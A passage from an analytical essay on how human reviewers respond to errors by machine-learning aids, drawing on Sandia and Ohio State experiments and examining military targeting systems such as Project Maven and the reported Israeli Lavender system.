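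A claim counted as "correct" if it appeared in its source document, whether or not it was true. The scoring also gave those 23.5 points to a new source even if it wasn't independent of the first, so a list could still make repetition look like corroboration. The tests assessed only the lists, not whether analysts who used them would reach better conclusions.

Some AIDA software also dropped alternatives before they could reach the final stage. *GAIA at SM-KBP 2020*, by Li, Lin and colleagues, describes a system that combined extraction models trained on different data. When the models disagreed, the system kept the answer from the one with the better training data. If one model classed the Brooklyn Bridge as a facility and another as a location, the system kept "facility". That loses little, but the same rule could discard an alternative that mattered. In the first two phases, the later stages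 could not check the original documents, because only the extraction stage received them. For the third phase, NIST gave the documents to all three stages.

The GAIA team called its results "highly competitive" in *GAIA at SM-KBP 2019*, and in 2020 it claimed top performance for its extraction stage, both on its own and as input to the later stages. These are the team's own comparisons with other entrants, and even the best entrant could miss many alternatives. Freedman, Chang and colleagues (2023) say in *GAIA*, the project's final report, that the team delivered its software for detecting claims to the Air Force Research Laboratory, but this does not establish that analysts used it.

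In 2019, the National Academies proposed a closer partnership in which the analyst and the software would form hypotheses together and the analyst would help rate them. The software would then search all available data for evidence for and against the top-rated ones. This would correct a search that looked only for supporting evidence. But the software wouldn't search for evidence on a hypothesis with a low initial rating, so the rating might stay low because nobody had looked.

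REASON is a later programme from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA wants software that works like an automated grammar checker but comments on the evidence and reasoning in an analyst's report. It would point out further evidence, including contrary evidence. According to programme text quoted by The Sociable, it would also help analysts determine which alternative explanations have the strongest support. AIDA was meant to produce alternatives from the raw material, whereas REASON would comment on work already under way, when an analyst may have settled on an explanation. Lehner and colleagues did not test whether their templates would help people assess a hypothesis they already favoured.

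IARPA planned to have an independent team test whether REASON helped analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports, which AIDA's scores did not measure. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* says the work would last nearly four years and that success was not guaranteed. It is unclear whether the programme was still active in 2025 or 2026, or whether its software had improved any analyst's conclusions.

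## How reviewers respond when the machine is wrong

The MITRE analysts received their hypotheses from the researchers. In a working pipeline, suggestions usually come from software, and analysts who have often seen it succeed may stop checking it. Two research programmes have measured how people perform when such software is wrong. At Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, researchers controlled the mistakes of a simulated image-recognition aid. At Ohio State University, engineers gave nurses an algorithm's predictions about intensive-care patients. In both programmes, correct output helped people, and wrong output often made them perform worse than they did without any.

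### Searching for a T among Ls

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia (2024) had in mind nuclear safeguards, the international checks that commercial nuclear energy is used peacefully. Safeguards analysts search satellite images, surveillance video and public photographs, and software could mark the objects that matter. The experiment used a much simpler laboratory task. Participants saw ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background and had to say whether one was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The others were L-like shapes with off-centre crossbars.

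In the first of five experiments, participants searched without help. In the other four, a blue box surrounded any letter that a machine had supposedly recognised as a T. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, so they could set the exact error rate and match the images so that unmarked Ts were no harder to see than marked ones.

A false mark is a box around an L in an image with no T, and a missing mark is the absence of a box in an image with a T. The error figures below exclude images that had a T in one place and a box around an L in another, because a participant who trusted that box would answer "target present" and be right by accident.

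The researchers recruited online workers and paid each two dollars to judge 120 images. They removed people who failed attention checks or scored below 60%, which left 1,435 across the five experiments. Without help, participants answered 80% of the questions correctly and found about 74% of the Ts. The second experiment compared six levels of machine accuracy, and even boxes that were right half the time raised the average score to 87%. The table shows three of the other levels.

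| Machine accuracy | Score from accepting every output | Participants' score | False marks rejected | Missing marks noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

The second column shows the calculated score of someone who always answers "present" when there is a box and "absent" when there isn't, including answers that are right by accident. Participants easily beat this score when the machine was poor, but their advantage shrank as the machine improved. With the 95% accurate machine, they scored 97%, about the same as someone who never looked at the letters. The researchers selected workers less strictly for Experiments 3 to 5. In Experiment 4, participants scored 92% with the 90% accurate machine, slightly below the calculated score.

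The last column is more worrying for anyone who relies on human review to catch a machine's misses. Participants with the 90% machine found only 52% of the unmarked Ts, while people with no machine found 74% of all Ts. The comparison probably understates the harm, because only the second experiment used workers with a strong record. But the 52% is imprecise, because each participant in the 90% group had only four unmarked Ts to find.

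False marks were much easier to handle than unmarked Ts, because participants only had to look inside the box instead of searching the whole image. Yet participants rejected significantly fewer false marks when the machine was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate.

Response times help separate automation bias from ordinary difficulty. In the third experiment, participants who wrongly accepted a false mark answered faster than those who rejected one, which suggests they hadn't checked the letter. When a mark was missing, they took about as long when they failed as when they succeeded. Many had apparently searched for the T without finding it, so a reminder to be careful would do little to help them.

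The Sandia boxes left the rest of the image visible, like the spotlight that Woods and his co-authors recommended. This gives reviewers a chance to catch what the machine misses, but they often don't. When every machine error in the third experiment was a missing mark, participants noticed between 37% and 48% of the errors, depending on the machine's accuracy.

The mix of errors also affected how closely people checked. When the machine was 90% accurate and most of its errors were missing marks, participants rejected 50% of the false marks and noticed 26% of the missing ones. When most of the errors were false marks, they rejected 89% and noticed 44%. Matzen and colleagues suggest that easily spotted errors keep people alert, although only the improvement on false marks was statistically significant. If they are right, lowering a filter's threshold could also make reviewers check more carefully.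 But it could backfire when reviewers have other work to do. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, people monitored a system while also tracking a target, and frequent false alarms harmed their performance more than misses did.

These figures are a limited guide to a real queue because base rates differ. At least 60% of the Sandia images contained a T, and most boxes were right. In the million-item example, less than 1% of what reached the reviewer was relevant, so a reviewer would soon learn to distrust the filter. The more likely mistake there is to dismiss a relevant item after seeing hundreds of worthless ones. The Sandia results apply more directly to software that usually labels or marks items correctly, such as a vehicle detector on clear images.

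### Cooling towers and nuclear experts

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues describe a second task, closer to safeguards work, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*. Participants judged whether photographs of real structures contained a cooling tower with the curved, narrow-waisted shape familiar from power stations. Windmills, smokestacks and plumes of steam served as distractors. One version had no aid, and the other had boxes that were correct 80% of the time. The researchers compared online workers with a few of Sandia's own experts on the nuclear fuel cycle.

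Correct output helped both groups. Wrong output, whether a false mark or a missing one, made the online workers less accurate than they were with no aid. The experts did no worse with wrong output than with no aid. They still handled false marks better than missing ones, but when the aid missed a tower, their accuracy was about the same as with no aid.

This is encouraging, since intelligence analysts are experts too. But the expert group was so small that the researchers called it a case study, and they could have missed a moderate effect. The task also suited the experts unusually well, because someone who knows what a cooling tower looks like can identify one with certainty. Gastelum and colleagues expect experts to behave more like novices when the equipment is unfamiliar. In *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, Divis, Howell and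 colleagues also found different patterns in a safeguards task and a general search task, and they recommend testing an aid on the job it is meant for.

Gastelum and colleagues conclude from both tasks that developers should prefer false marks to missing ones. A reviewer can reject a false mark by looking at it, or ask a colleague if unsure, but has no reason to ask about a tower they haven't noticed. The advice makes sense when there are few extra marks, but in the million-item example the reviewer had to check about 5,000 more items for each additional find.

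They also advise developers to stop pursuing small gains in accuracy once a model is reasonably good. The average scores don't fully support this advice, because participants scored higher with each increase in machine accuracy. A more accurate machine also leaves fewer errors for people to miss. In the second experiment, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% cut the missing marks from eight to four per person. Participants noticed a smaller share of them, but the number they overlooked still fell from about 2.6 to 1.9.

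### Nurses and misleading predictions

The Ohio State study tested a harder kind of judgment that required people to weigh ambiguous signs. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Because Woods is a co-author, the study extends his school's criticism of filtering rather than independently confirming it.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses played the part of nurses monitoring patients remotely. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient, up to 10. Performing well meant giving high ratings to patients who were about to have an emergency and low ratings to the others.

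Every case came with a chart of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. The researchers varied what the software added to it:

- nothing
- a predicted probability that the patient would soon need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that nurses performed 53% to 67% better with the software than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

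The researchers measured changes in nurses' concern as a percentage of the gap between their average ratings of emergencies and other patients without the software, so performance could be more than 100% worse. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that unaided nurses give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a difference of three points. If a misleading prediction lowers the rating of an emergency by three points, performance is 100% worse, and the emergency looks like an ordinary case. If it lowers the rating by 3.6 points, performance is 120% worse, and the nurse is less worried about the emergency than about a typical stable patient. A correct prediction that raises the rating by 1.8 points improves performance by 60%.

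The measure therefore shows how far the software moved people's judgments, but not how many patients they would have failed to help. That number would depend on how concerned a nurse must be before acting. If nurses call a doctor at a rating of 3 or above, an emergency rated 3.4 still gets attention.

The nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and misleading predictions led them to misjudge some patients whom they judged easily without the software. The researchers think the predictions changed how the nurses interpreted the chart. Their follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses were not being lazy or deliberately deferring to the software.

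Averages can hide such a failure. A simplified example uses the midpoints of the two ranges, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and treats every prediction as either most correct or most misleading. If 5% of predictions mislead, average performance is still about 52% better than without the software (0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108). The average gain falls to zero only when 36% mislead. A hospital that looked only at the average could adopt software that makes nurses overlook the difference between an emergency and a stable patient in one case out of twenty.

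### From intensive care to sensor analysis

Like the nurses, sensor analysts see data they can partly interpret themselves, together with a score from software that is usually right. The effects in the Ohio State results probably run in the same direction for analysts, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

The participants were mostly students recruited through a course, and the twelve licensed nurses were too few to show whether professional experience gives much protection against a machine's errors. The researchers did adjust for clinical experience, and they argue from the wider literature that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from such errors. Sandia's experts seem to contradict this, but the difference may come from the tasks. The cooling-tower experts could settle the question by looking, as can an analyst checking whether a box contains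 a truck. An analyst deciding whether a faint spectrum indicates a chemical leak is more like the nurses, because the data allow more than one answer and a prediction can influence the decision.

The small number of cases is a greater limitation than the type of participant. With 462 people, the researchers could accurately measure how a particular misleading prediction affected judgments. But the study had only ten patients, and only some of them were shown with the worst predictions. Other patients might have produced a much larger or smaller effect.

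Sensor analysts may also be more exposed to the machine's errors than the nurses in one respect. The nurses could always read the chart, which sometimes contained evidence against the prediction. Hyperspectral analysts and the operators of a drone that sends no video have less evidence to check the machine's output against, even if they are more experienced.

### Joint activity testing

The Ohio State engineers use their results to argue for a method they call joint activity testing. Morey and Rayo describe it in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* as a way to evaluate people and machine together as the challenge increases. Their laboratory has used it in healthcare and intelligence analysis, mostly in projects with 20 to 30 participants.

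The testers choose cases that range from easy to hard and include strong, mediocre and poor machine performance. People judge the cases with and without the machine. The testers then plot the results against difficulty on graphs that can show both speed and accuracy, which Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls joint performance graphs. A line that falls gradually indicates that the team of person and machine copes with harder cases, while a sudden drop shows where the team becomes brittle, meaning that it fails abruptly outside the conditions it handles well.

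A hypothetical example shows why the method keeps the results separate. Suppose analysts are right 80% of the time without a machine, and two aids are each correct on 900 of 1,000 items.

| | Analysts' accuracy when the aid is right | Analysts' accuracy when the aid is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Aid B | 91% | 81% | 90% |

The average gives a buyer no reason to prefer either aid. But on the 100 items the aid gets wrong, analysts do far worse with aid A than they do alone, while aid B does them no harm. Aid A might still suit a job in which its errors fall on unimportant items, but aid B is clearly safer where an adversary can learn to trigger those errors.

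Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) gives two minimum requirements based on the nursing study. Organisations should test people and AI together, and the tests should cover the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak. Sandia met much of that standard by reporting separate figures for false and missing marks, though its researchers did not vary how hard the images were.

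The method's developers acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and that it requires expertise in both the work and the experimental design. The university promotes the method for commercial use, which gives the team an interest in its adoption. None of this weakens the case for reporting results separately, which any evaluator could do without using the whole method.

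The developers' claim that joint activity testing can predict performance beyond the tested cases deserves more caution. A downward trend in performance predicts results on harder cases only if those cases are hard in the same way as the tested ones. Novel data may be hard in a way that nobody measured. Testers also choose the cases, so a threat they haven't imagined will be missing from both the test and the filter.

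A test of a two-stage pipeline has to start with raw data. If testers give reviewers only the items that the filter passed, they measure only the second stage.

### Warnings and explanations

A warning is the easiest fix to try. In the last two Sandia experiments, Matzen and colleagues tested several warnings by giving groups different final instructions before the task. The table averages each group's results over three levels of machine accuracy.

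| Instruction | Missing marks noticed |
|---|---|
| Do your best to classify every image correctly | 26% |
| Look out for missing marks in particular | 31% |
| Look out for machine errors in general | 37% |
| Above all, correctly identify the images that have no T | 42% |

The specific warning barely helped. The most successful instruction did not mention missing marks, but it led people to search the unmarked images thoroughly to confirm that they were empty, and they found Ts there. Giving people a specific task seems more useful than warning them. Even so, the best group missed more than half of the unmarked Ts.

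Matzen and colleagues cite a study by Melina Kunar and Derrick Watson of computer aids for breast-cancer screening. Kunar and Watson found that warning people that the aid might make them miss a cancer had little effect. Telling them not to use its marks at all did improve their performance when the marks were wrong, but ignoring the marks also means losing the benefit of the correct ones.

A more ambitious fix is to have the software explain its answers, so that a person might notice when the reasons are poor. The annotations in the Ohio State study served as explanations by highlighting the data that bore on the patient's condition. Adding them to the predictions did not significantly change the nurses' performance. Nurses followed misleading predictions even when the highlighted data did not support them. Rayo said that whatever effect the annotations had "was roundly overwhelmed" by the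 solid red bar that displayed the software's prediction.

This is strong evidence against assuming that explanations will prevent automation bias, but the study tested only one form of explanation beside one very prominent display. The annotations might have had more effect beside a less conspicuous prediction. When nurses saw the annotations without a prediction, good software still improved their performance and bad software still worsened it, but both effects were smaller. An agency that fears rare, serious errors might reasonably prefer to show annotations alone.

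Matzen and colleagues describe similarly disappointing results elsewhere, where users ignored explanations or came to trust a model more than their own judgment because of them. Explanations are also of little help when software misses something, because they accompany an output, and when the software marks nothing there is usually no output to explain. A system could in principle explain why it considered part of an image empty, but it would have to do so for every part it considered empty, and nobody would read all of those explanations.

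### Recording a judgment first

If seeing a prediction changes how reviewers interpret data, they could interpret the data first. Each reviewer would record an answer, see the software's prediction, and then decide whether to change the answer.

In 1994 Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy tested tools that helped aviation professionals reroute airliners around bad weather. In one version, the professionals sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, the computer proposed a route without being asked. When that proposal was poor, people who received it were more likely to adopt a poor route than people who had sketched their own. Seeing a proposal early seemed to make them explore the alternatives less widely.

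Neither the Sandia experiments nor the Ohio State study compared showing reviewers the machine's marks from the start with showing them after an unaided search, but Sandia's figures give some idea of the possible gain from searching first. Suppose an image collection contains 100 Ts and a machine marks 90 of them. A reviewer who sees the marks from the start accepts all 90 and notices 52% of the remaining ten, finding about 95 in all. A reviewer who searches alone first finds 74% of those ten, then sees the marks and accepts all 90, finding about 97 in all and missing about three Ts instead of five.

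This is close to the best possible result. It assumes that reviewers keep the Ts they found themselves when they see that the machine did not mark them, and some reviewers would surely drop theirs. It also assumes that the machine misses Ts at random. Sandia arranged its images to make that true, but in real work the same faint or hidden targets are often hard for both the detector and the person to find.

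The main drawback of having reviewers search before they see the machine's marks is the time it takes, since marks are useful largely because they spare people a search. A drone operator watching several feeds could not search first, and neither could a spectral analyst who depends on software to make the data readable. An intermediate arrangement would show the analyst the processed spectrum and withhold only the name of the best match until the analyst had written down some candidates. The alternative-causes template from the MITRE experiment could be used for that step.

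Recording reviewers' first answers is also useful even if it doesn't improve their final ones. An organisation could count how often the machine led reviewers to change a correct answer to a wrong one, and how often it led them to correct a wrong one. Those counts would provide a continuing joint activity test on real work, at least for items whose true nature later became known.

In a two-stage pipeline, however, it is difficult to hide the software's answer. The queue contains only items that the filter selected, so reviewers know that the filter marked each one as relevant. To get independent judgments, the organisation would have to mix in some rejected items, which could come from the discard sample, and conceal which were which. Reviewers would then check the filter's rejections as part of their normal work, though at low base rates they would almost never find a relevant one.

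### Software that comments on an answer

A further step is to let the person answer and have the software only comment. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested this arrangement in 1999 with hospital blood-bank technologists, who had to work out which antibodies were present in a patient's blood. The technologists did the analysis themselves on a computer, and the software commented when they broke a rule of good practice or reached a conclusion that conflicted with the test results. Those who received its comments made fewer wrong identifications than those who did not.

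Software that critiques a person's answer has an advantage over software that proposes one, because the person has already examined the evidence and reached a judgment. When the software is wrong, its comment has to change the person's mind rather than supply their first opinion. It also interrupts less often, because it comments only when its result differs from the person's. IARPA's REASON programme applied the same idea to draft intelligence reports.

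The blood-bank result is hard to transfer to sensor analysis because antibody identification has established procedures, so software can recognise a skipped step without knowing the right answer. An analyst deciding what an unfamiliar object might be has no comparable procedure. The software could still check whether the analyst had considered a sensor fault or looked at a second source. But a comment such as "this is probably a truck" would suggest an answer after the analyst had already reached one, and its value would depend on how reliable the classifier was and how firmly the analyst held the first answer.

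Critiquing software is also limited because it can point out a vehicle the analyst overlooked only if it detected the vehicle itself. If both missed it, the software makes no comment, and the analyst may take that as approval. Similarly, in the Sandia experiments, an image without a box seemed to need no search. A designer could reduce the danger by having the software list what it checked, so that the lack of a comment on a region it never examined would not look like agreement.

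None of these repairs can recover data that the filter discarded, because they all work on what the reviewer receives.

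## Military systems that propose targets from surveillance data

Nobody was hurt when participants in the Sandia and Ohio State experiments accepted a machine's mistake, but in military targeting the same mistake can lead to a strike. The US programme Project Maven began in 2017 with software that marked objects in drone video. By 2026, a system developed from it was helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day. Press investigations describe Israeli systems that ranked people and buildings in Gaza as possible targets.

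Outsiders can check little of this. According to Lawfare's review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, Maven's budget is classified and the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. The most detailed accounts of the Israeli systems come from anonymous officers.

### From drone video to a yellow box

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones carried more cameras than there were trained analysts to watch them, and some recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this problem and gives a commercial comparison from 2022, when an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

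Maven was originally meant to reduce the hours people spent watching video. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the programme, described the first version to an audience in Washington in June 2017, C4ISRNET reported. The software draws a box around each object it recognises (detection), names the object and attaches a level of confidence (classification), and notifies the analyst when a chosen kind of object appears (alerting), such as the white pickup trucks that US forces were then chasing around Mosul. The detections would later go onto a map. The programme started with small tactical drones because they had the fewest analysts.

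Cukor also hoped for software that could recognise activities. He said that if three people were digging a hole in the middle of nowhere, they were planting a bomb, and that the eventual goal was to find everyone in a city who was digging a hole. But people also dig holes to lay pipes and plant trees. Suppose 1,000 groups dig holes in a city, and five of them are planting bombs. Software that detected digging perfectly would still be wrong 99.5% of the time if it labelled every hole as a bomb. An analyst who received only the label would not see the innocent explanations.

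By 2026, the name Maven covered several programmes. The object detectors are one source of data for the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform built by the software company Palantir. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected its version to 179 data sources by 2024. When a detector finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears on the user's screen. An analyst is responsible for validating the label. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user can then select the target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, time and fuel, order the strike, and watch its effects without leaving the platform.

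Language models add another stage. A former Maven official told Manson that the models could take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. An analyst who relied on a model's summary of those patterns would be two steps removed from the video.

CSIS argues that the platform can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous. Its most striking evidence is a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The exercises are good evidence that the system saves labour, but weaker evidence about rigour, because CSIS doesn't report how many of the proposed targets were wrong.

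Reviewers can also confirm that an object is labelled correctly without establishing that it is a valid target. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that US personnel had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed two farm workers and maimed a third, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

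If this account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, and an analyst checking the detection would have confirmed it. But a vehicle detector cannot determine who is inside, which was what mattered. It is unclear from the account what else the commander knew and how much the detection influenced him.

Shabibi also reports that civilian deaths from US strikes in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes also contributed to the rise. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the increase, if any, Maven caused.

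### Accuracy in deserts, jungle and snow

The published accuracy figures are old, and they vary greatly with the object and its surroundings. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a figure from the first combat trials, which began in the Middle East in December 2017. In 2024, Bloomberg published figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps for tanks. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, compares Afghanistan with the Philippines.

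| Objects and conditions | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| People, vehicles and buildings, Middle East, a week into trials | About 80% |
| Models used in Afghanistan | 70% |
| The same kind of models in the Philippines | 30% |
| Tanks, 18th Airborne Corps | About 60% (human analysts: 84%) |
| Tanks on a snowy day | As low as 30% |

The models had learned to recognise people against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines people walked in front of thick green jungle. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. These are all novel data in the sense used earlier, even though a person would easily recognise a tank without a turret. Adapting the software takes time because a single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled training images.

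The reports do not define "success", which could mean recall, precision or something else. Suppose the tank figures are recall, and analysts have time to check every mark the software makes and recognise 84% of the tanks it marks. Of 100 tanks, the software and analysts together would find about 50 (0.60 × 0.84 × 100), while analysts who watched all the footage would find 84. But the programme exists because analysts cannot watch it all, and if they could watch only a tenth, they would find about eight. On these assumptions, the software helps whenever analysts could otherwise watch less than 60% of the footage, or less than 30% on a snowy day. Maven could therefore be much worse than a person at recognising tanks and still help analysts find far more of them.

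This reasoning supports using Maven to search video, but not treating a mark as good evidence that an object is a tank. The strength of that evidence depends on precision and on how common tanks are in the area.

Claims about newer models are more favourable but less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, runs the image-recognition side of Maven. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA says it has improved the models' accuracy to "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no numbers. CSIS also reports dramatic improvement since 2024. Neither breaks the results down by object or terrain, and no comparable breakdown seems to have replaced the older figures. A good average would be of little use to a commander entering a new region if a change of background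 can still reduce the success rate by 40 percentage points.

Matching human performance may also be the wrong standard. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a RAND study sponsored by the Pentagon, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) argue that this standard applies less widely than it appears to. Even where it applies, it sets only a minimum and doesn't show how much a system helps. They also give an artificial example in which the less accurate of two systems is more useful for choosing what analysts should read. This can happen in the earlier million-item example, where a program that discarded everything would classify 99.99% of the items correctly, while the filter that found 90 of the 100 relevant items classified only 99% correctly.

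### Intelligence that "no human hands" have touched

NGA also distributes some products that nobody has reviewed. In June 2025, its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency had adopted a standard border for them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he explains that the border is meant to tell commanders, the defense secretary and the president that a product is entirely machine-generated, so that they can assess it and ask further questions.

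The border includes a table that shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result. The distinction is useful because automatically distributing an analyst's finding is much less risky than automatically interpreting an image. NGA would not release an example, so outsiders cannot tell whether the border also includes a confidence level, other possible interpretations or a link to the original image.

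Without these, a recipient would know to be careful but could not check the product. The Sandia experiments also give little reason to expect a warning alone to help much. Whitworth said that for targeting, warning of attack and safe navigation, a model might need to be "humble enough" to let a person double-check. His remarks describe good practice and do not establish a rule that a person must check every machine-generated product before someone uses it to select a target.

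### A school listed as a naval facility

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings of their investigation until after the US elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

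The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch. But the US targeting database still listed the site as a Guard naval facility. Staff loaded it into Maven with that classification, along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The reported failure therefore began with an outdated database entry rather than an object detection error.

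In 2019 an analyst recorded remarks about the change in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Over the following years, others reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. A review that starts from the old classification does not independently support it, though a planner might have felt reassured to learn that the site had passed several reviews.

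Reviewers before the strike also had less time and help than those in earlier conflicts. Preparing a list of proposed targets once took staff hours, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Central Command had reduced its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on that team reviewed the site. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Much of the planning took place beforehand, so this average doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each target.

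Sources disagree about how far Maven contributed to the school strike in Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated information, though it was unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. It adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite images with older ones.

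A later report, Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, complicates both versions. It relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Both accounts could be true if the warnings reached the commanders but not all the staff who used Maven. If CNN is right, though, a better warning would not have been enough, because the commanders had already decided to go ahead without a fresh check.

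It is also unclear how much the software chose. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped select weapons. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, attributes about 1,000 suggested targets on the first day to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was part of the Maven Smart System. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. A point of interest can become a target after people and other programs have worked on it, so the last two reports may describe different stages of the same process.

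### The systems reported in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system that proposed people rather than objects as targets. His article *"Lavender"*, published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, a second program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked man entered his family home, and the military often bombed him there.

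The Israeli military disputed this description in statements to +972 and the Guardian. It said that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant.

| | Unnamed officers | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates people from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
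| Inputs | Signs such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses | Existing intelligence about members of armed groups |
| Errors | About 10% of marked people, from a manual check of several hundred | No figure given |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | An independent examination by an analyst |

A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures as targets. The military described it on its own website in November 2023, saying that the software extracts intelligence automatically and produces recommendations, which a human analyst compares with their own identification.

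There is also some official evidence that Israeli intelligence had ranked people by software before the war. An officer from Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence unit, gave a public lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023 about a tool used in Gaza in 2021, which started with known members of a group and looked for others with similar characteristics. The lecture makes the unnamed officers' description of Lavender more plausible and the military's broad denial harder to accept. It does not confirm the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate or the 20-second checks, which still depend on those officers' accounts. Human Rights Watch examined the systems later in 2024, but its analysis is not fully independent confirmation because it drew partly on the same journalism.

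If the officers' figures are right, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people, or 10% of the 37,000 on its list. A test that counted how many civilians it correctly left unmarked could still have reported a success rate above 99.8%, because 3,700 is less than 0.2% of Gaza's population of more than two million. The 10% figure comes from checking marked people, so it describes precision and doesn't show how many militants the software missed. Some people on the list may never have become the target of a strike.

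The result also depended on what the checkers counted as a militant. One officer said that the people who trained the software had used the term loosely, applying it even to civil-defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have approved some of the resulting errors.

A 20-second check that a target is male could catch very few of these mistakes. It would catch a woman the software had marked, but not a male civil-defence worker or a man who had acquired a militant's old phone. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one analyst. Longer checks would have required either many more analysts or far fewer targets.

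### What the reviewers could see, compare and record

The Maven Smart System shows a reviewer the video behind a yellow box on the same screen, and its map can show radar, intercepted signals and documents from the same area. This access is most useful for checking whether an object is a truck. At Minab the reviewers needed a current image and the remarks from 2019, and there is no evidence that either reached them. Abraham's sources said they were not required to examine the raw intelligence behind a Lavender rating. The Israeli military's statement implies that analysts did examine other evidence, but it does not specify what they had to look at or for how long.

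Having many sources does not make them independent. Two of Maven's data feeds may show the same database entry, and a satellite photograph of a walled building near a naval base does little to confirm that the building is military. The signs reported for Lavender could also have a common cause. A man who fled his home might change his address and phone, and join a messaging group to find his relatives. Software that treated these as three separate signs of militancy would count one displacement three times. These signs also become less useful in a war that displaces most of the population, because so many civilians show them.

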